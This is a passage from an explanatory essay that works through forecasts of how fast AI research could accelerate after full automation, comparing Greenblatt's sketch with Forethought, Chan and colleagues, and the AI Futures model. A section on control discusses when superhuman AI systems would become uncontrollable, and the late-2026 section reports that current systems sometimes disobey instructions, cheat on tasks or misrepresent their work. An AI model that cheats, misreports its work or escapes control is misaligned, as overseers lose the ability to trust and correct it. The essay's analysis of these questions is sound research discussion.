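*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* similarly uses real data on how fast AI has crossed the human range on various measures to estimate how quickly it improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as two median-to-best gaps above the best human at the company. Within a year, AI would pass that mark in Greenblatt's first example but fall just short in his corrected one, so a modest change in the crossing time can decide whether AI reaches it.

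Greenblatt thinks this method may turn out to be the best, but only after full automation, when people can look back at the preceding years. It can use any measure that rises smoothly past the best humans, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher gets from a given amount of compute. It will work less well if AI's strengths develop in a very different order from people's.

### Why short timelines go with fast takeoff

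Greenblatt says the method also gives one reason to expect short timelines and fast takeoff to go together. If full automation comes soon, AI has probably been crossing the human range quickly, and extrapolating that fast rate gives a larger gain in the following year. The link is weaker if automation comes early because AI had less far to go than people thought, since AI need not have been improving quickly in that case.

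*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* finds the same pattern in its simulations. In 17% of them, better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the last. The share rises to 35% among simulations in which AI surpasses human coders in 2027. Some of this increase follows from the model's assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste.

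Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, isn't sure the pattern is right. If automation comes later, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed may use it very inefficiently. AI systems could quickly find much more efficient ones, and takeoff might be extremely fast after a long wait.

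## What does the sketch imply about the speed of takeoff?

The sketch describes a fast takeoff only because Greenblatt assumes that automated researchers would make six OOMs of software progress in their first year. His exchange rate converts OOMs of effective compute into copies, speed and skill, and would give the same result however long those OOMs took.

### Six OOMs in years of ordinary progress

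Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research puts the growth of effective compute at about 15-fold a year. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use tenfold a year in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates how far AI could improve itself without new chips. Both rates include growth in hardware, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year covers software alone.

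| Yearly growth in effective compute | What the rate covers | Years to gain six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (Greenblatt) | Software and hardware | 5.1 |
| 10-fold (Forethought) | Software and hardware | 6 |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | Software only | 7.7 |

The sixfold rate is the best baseline for the sketch, since all six of the sketch's OOMs come from software. By that measure, automated researchers would have to improve software 7.7 times as fast as people recently have, for a year. Forethought attributes only half of its tenfold growth to software, or half an OOM a year, so by its figures they would have to be 12 times as fast.

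### How Forethought estimates the first year

The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much labour of the same average quality, whereas Greenblatt starts with instances close to the best in the world. Three quantities largely determine how much progress follows.

One is the initial speed-up. Having 30 times as many copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, would not make progress 900 times as fast, because the copies share a fixed supply of compute for experiments and partly duplicate each other's work. In Forethought's formula, the pace of progress rises with the square root of thinking speed, so the faster thinking makes progress 5.5 times as fast. The extra copies multiply that by 2.8, for a total of 15. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28. The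 paper's median estimate is lower, at 8 with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easy improvements.

The second is the return to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Better software supplies more AI labour, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. The best data, from computer vision, give an *r* of 1.4. Forethought doubles this because efficient training also produces more capable models, raises it again for improvements made after pretraining, then lowers it because the supply of chips is fixed and ideas run out. The result is a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the data do little to settle whether progress would accelerate.

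The last is the distance to the limits of software. Forethought guesses that training could become 2 to 6 OOMs more efficient before matching human learning, and could improve by a further 4 to 10 OOMs after that. Returns fall steadily as software approaches the limit. If the limit were only six OOMs away, Greenblatt's median would require the company to exhaust all possible software progress in a year.

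Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, these thresholds are 3 and 10 OOMs. A rough interpolation between them, which is not in the paper, gives a median of a little under 4 OOMs and roughly a one in three chance of reaching 6.

Much of the gap between 4 and 6 OOMs comes from different estimates of how fast software has progressed recently. A steady eightfold speed-up produces 4 OOMs a year on Forethought's estimate, but 5.2 on Greenblatt's estimate of 4.5-fold a year. Acceleration matters less to the median result than one might expect, because at the median *r* progress speeds up at first and then slows after a few OOMs.

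Using Greenblatt's exchange rate, Forethought also says that six OOMs would turn 30,000 top experts thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed. It says each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

A footnote shows that this "3X" comes from Greenblatt's rank-order model, which he likes less than the SD model. It assumes that the median technical employee at a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world, three factors of ten below the best. Six OOMs of effective compute improve rank by eight factors of ten, or about 2.7 times that gap. In a field of 2 million, someone ranked 1,000th is only about 1.6 SDs below the best, so the SD model's gain of 7.2 SDs would be more than four times the gap. In another footnote, Greenblatt concedes that the 30,000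 top experts are better than the average researchers the simulation starts with.

### Why the starting pace matters so much

Chan and colleagues model a similar feedback loop but get a much slower first year. In their equation, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much additional researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averages from three subfields of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

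The sketch assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace of progress. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, so the first year brings just under four doublings, or about 1.1 OOMs (this calculation is not in the paper). The figure is low because the model starts at today's pace and includes no jump in speed when an enormous AI workforce replaces a few thousand people.

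But the same equation reaches six OOMs before the end of the 19th month. If the starting pace were only 1.6 times as fast, it would reach all six within the first year. With Forethought's median jump of 8, it would reach them in less than two and a half months. A model of this kind can therefore give almost any answer for the first year, depending on the starting speed, which nobody has measured. It also assumes the returns to research stay constant. For two of the three subfields, the 90% intervals for *r* extend below 1, where progress would slow.

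The equation also becomes implausible well before six OOMs. Its 20th doubling would take less than a day, far less than it now takes to train a large model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, however large the improvement in each generation. Progress could still be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a finite date.

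Frontier training runs can take three months or more. With four generations in a year, each would need to gain 1.5 OOMs, or about 32-fold, to reach Greenblatt's six OOMs. With one generation a month, each would need about a threefold gain. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, or improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Forethought's odds hardly change when it assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far such workarounds can go.

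### Compute and scale

Better software doesn't provide more chips for testing ideas. In Forethought's formula, labour can substitute for compute indefinitely, so researchers who think 100 times as fast always make progress ten times as fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that labour and compute may instead be strong complements. In that case, more labour would add less and less, and the feedback loop could weaken long before six OOMs.

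The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need compute in proportion to that used in the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone would not remove this limit, because they would make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same factor. But researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and a large AI workforce might learn to extrapolate better or find ideas that need less testing.

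Forethought adds that growth in compute hasn't increased the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, since the frontier has grown too. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario also thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by only 40%. Their guess is some evidence against a severe bottleneck, but it is weak evidence of what happens when labour grows a thousandfold.

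Past software progress may also have depended on growing compute in a less visible way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large efficiency gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Chan and colleagues infer that estimates of *r* from a period of rapid scaling are probably too high for a world with fixed hardware.

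Forethought's estimate already corrects for this. In image recognition, efficiency doubles every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, compared with every nine months on another measure. The correction cuts *r* from 3 to 1.7. The objection is therefore a reason to lower Forethought's 1.2 further only if the effect is larger for language models than for image recognition.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical. Forethought reports that they doubt a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

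### The sketch at one, three and six OOMs

A reader who accepts the exchange rate but not the forecast can apply the rate to fewer OOMs. The table uses Greenblatt's starting workforce and unrounded rates. Its results for one and three OOMs are not in his essay.

| | 1 OOM | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances in parallel | 60,000 | 540,000 | 14.6 million |
| Speed relative to a human | 62x | 98x | 191x |
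| Equivalent human workers | 3.75 million | 53 million | 2.8 billion |
| Skill in AI research, SDs above the best human | 0.7 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Skill in other research fields, SDs above the best human | 0.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

Even Erdil and Barnett's single OOM gives the company the equivalent of several million researchers, each slightly better than any person. The 0.7 SD figure may be too high, since Greenblatt thinks the rank-order model could fit better near the top of the human range. Under that model, the instances would improve only from the level of the 10th best person in the world to that of the best person across two Earths.

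The difference between three and six OOMs also matters for control. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems 4 SDs above the human range "might just barely be controllable", given strict limits on their speed and number and extensive human auditing. Under the exchange rate, AI passes that level after about four OOMs, which is close to the median implied by Forethought's results. At six OOMs, he expects the systems to be uncontrollable with existing kinds of methods. If companies go as fast as possible and care little about control, he puts the chance of avoiding egregious security failures at 10–20%.

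### Superintelligence on the AI Futures Project's definitions

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is two median-to-best gaps above the best researcher at an AI company. On Greenblatt's figures, those two gaps total 6 SDs, so reaching that level takes five OOMs of effective compute at the exchange rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM.

Full superintelligence requires a similar lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, measured by the gap between the median professional and the best. In a field of 2 million people, that gap is 5 SDs, so the target is twice that, or 10 SDs, above the best. The AI instances in Greenblatt's sketch start 1 SD below the best human in most fields, so they have 11 SDs to gain, which takes about nine OOMs. Under the rank-order model, the earlier milestone takes nearly seven OOMs and full superintelligence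 takes about 11. All four OOM figures are calculated from Greenblatt's rates.

In Greenblatt's median case, the first year would therefore produce a superintelligent AI researcher but not superintelligence in every field. Superintelligence in every field would take nine OOMs, which is between his median and his 75th percentile of 12, so his estimates imply a 25% to 50% chance of reaching it within a year.

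*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives similar odds, although it measures from an earlier point, when AI can do all of a company's coding but not yet all of its research. With co-author Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of that point and 43% within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. The developers have since added retraining time to the model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

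The older *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027 estimated that human researchers would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best researcher to a superintelligent one. Its 80% interval ran from 2.3 to 380 years, which shows how uncertain the distance is. At Greenblatt's rate of software progress, human researchers would cover five OOMs in under eight years.

In the newer model, a researcher whose research taste is 3.1 SDs above the median also gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, or about 1.5 times as much per SD. Six OOMs at 1.2 SDs each would then make every experiment about 21 times as valuable. One reader of the model had no idea whether the pattern would hold that far. The developers' evidence for it within the human range comes from a survey of 12 people.

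If taste improves quickly enough, it can drive accelerating progress without more compute or better coding. In the model's median case, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, though doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, calculated from the model's median parameters. On these figures, his rate alone doesn't imply runaway progress. Reaching his six OOMs would require a large initial jump, faster returns to taste, or help from the extra copies and speed.

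### Where automation stands in late 2026

The sketch's timeline has not started, because current AI systems still need too much human help to meet Greenblatt's condition for full automation. Chan and colleagues report that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that they can't complete some tasks at all. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that succeed on benchmarks also don't always make real work faster.

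One automated pipeline has generated research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, and note that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

Even so, automation is advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that last months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

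Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining acceleration by itself. For that to happen, each additional point of AI ability on Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, although the effect has been growing.

Some of the gains that the sketch places after full automation could arrive earlier, because AI systems that already speed up research will use up some of the easier improvements and leave fewer for the first year of full automation. Forethought tested this with a gradual build-up over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 18% to 32%, but the test also used more generous assumptions about returns to research and the distance to the limits, which probably explain the increase.
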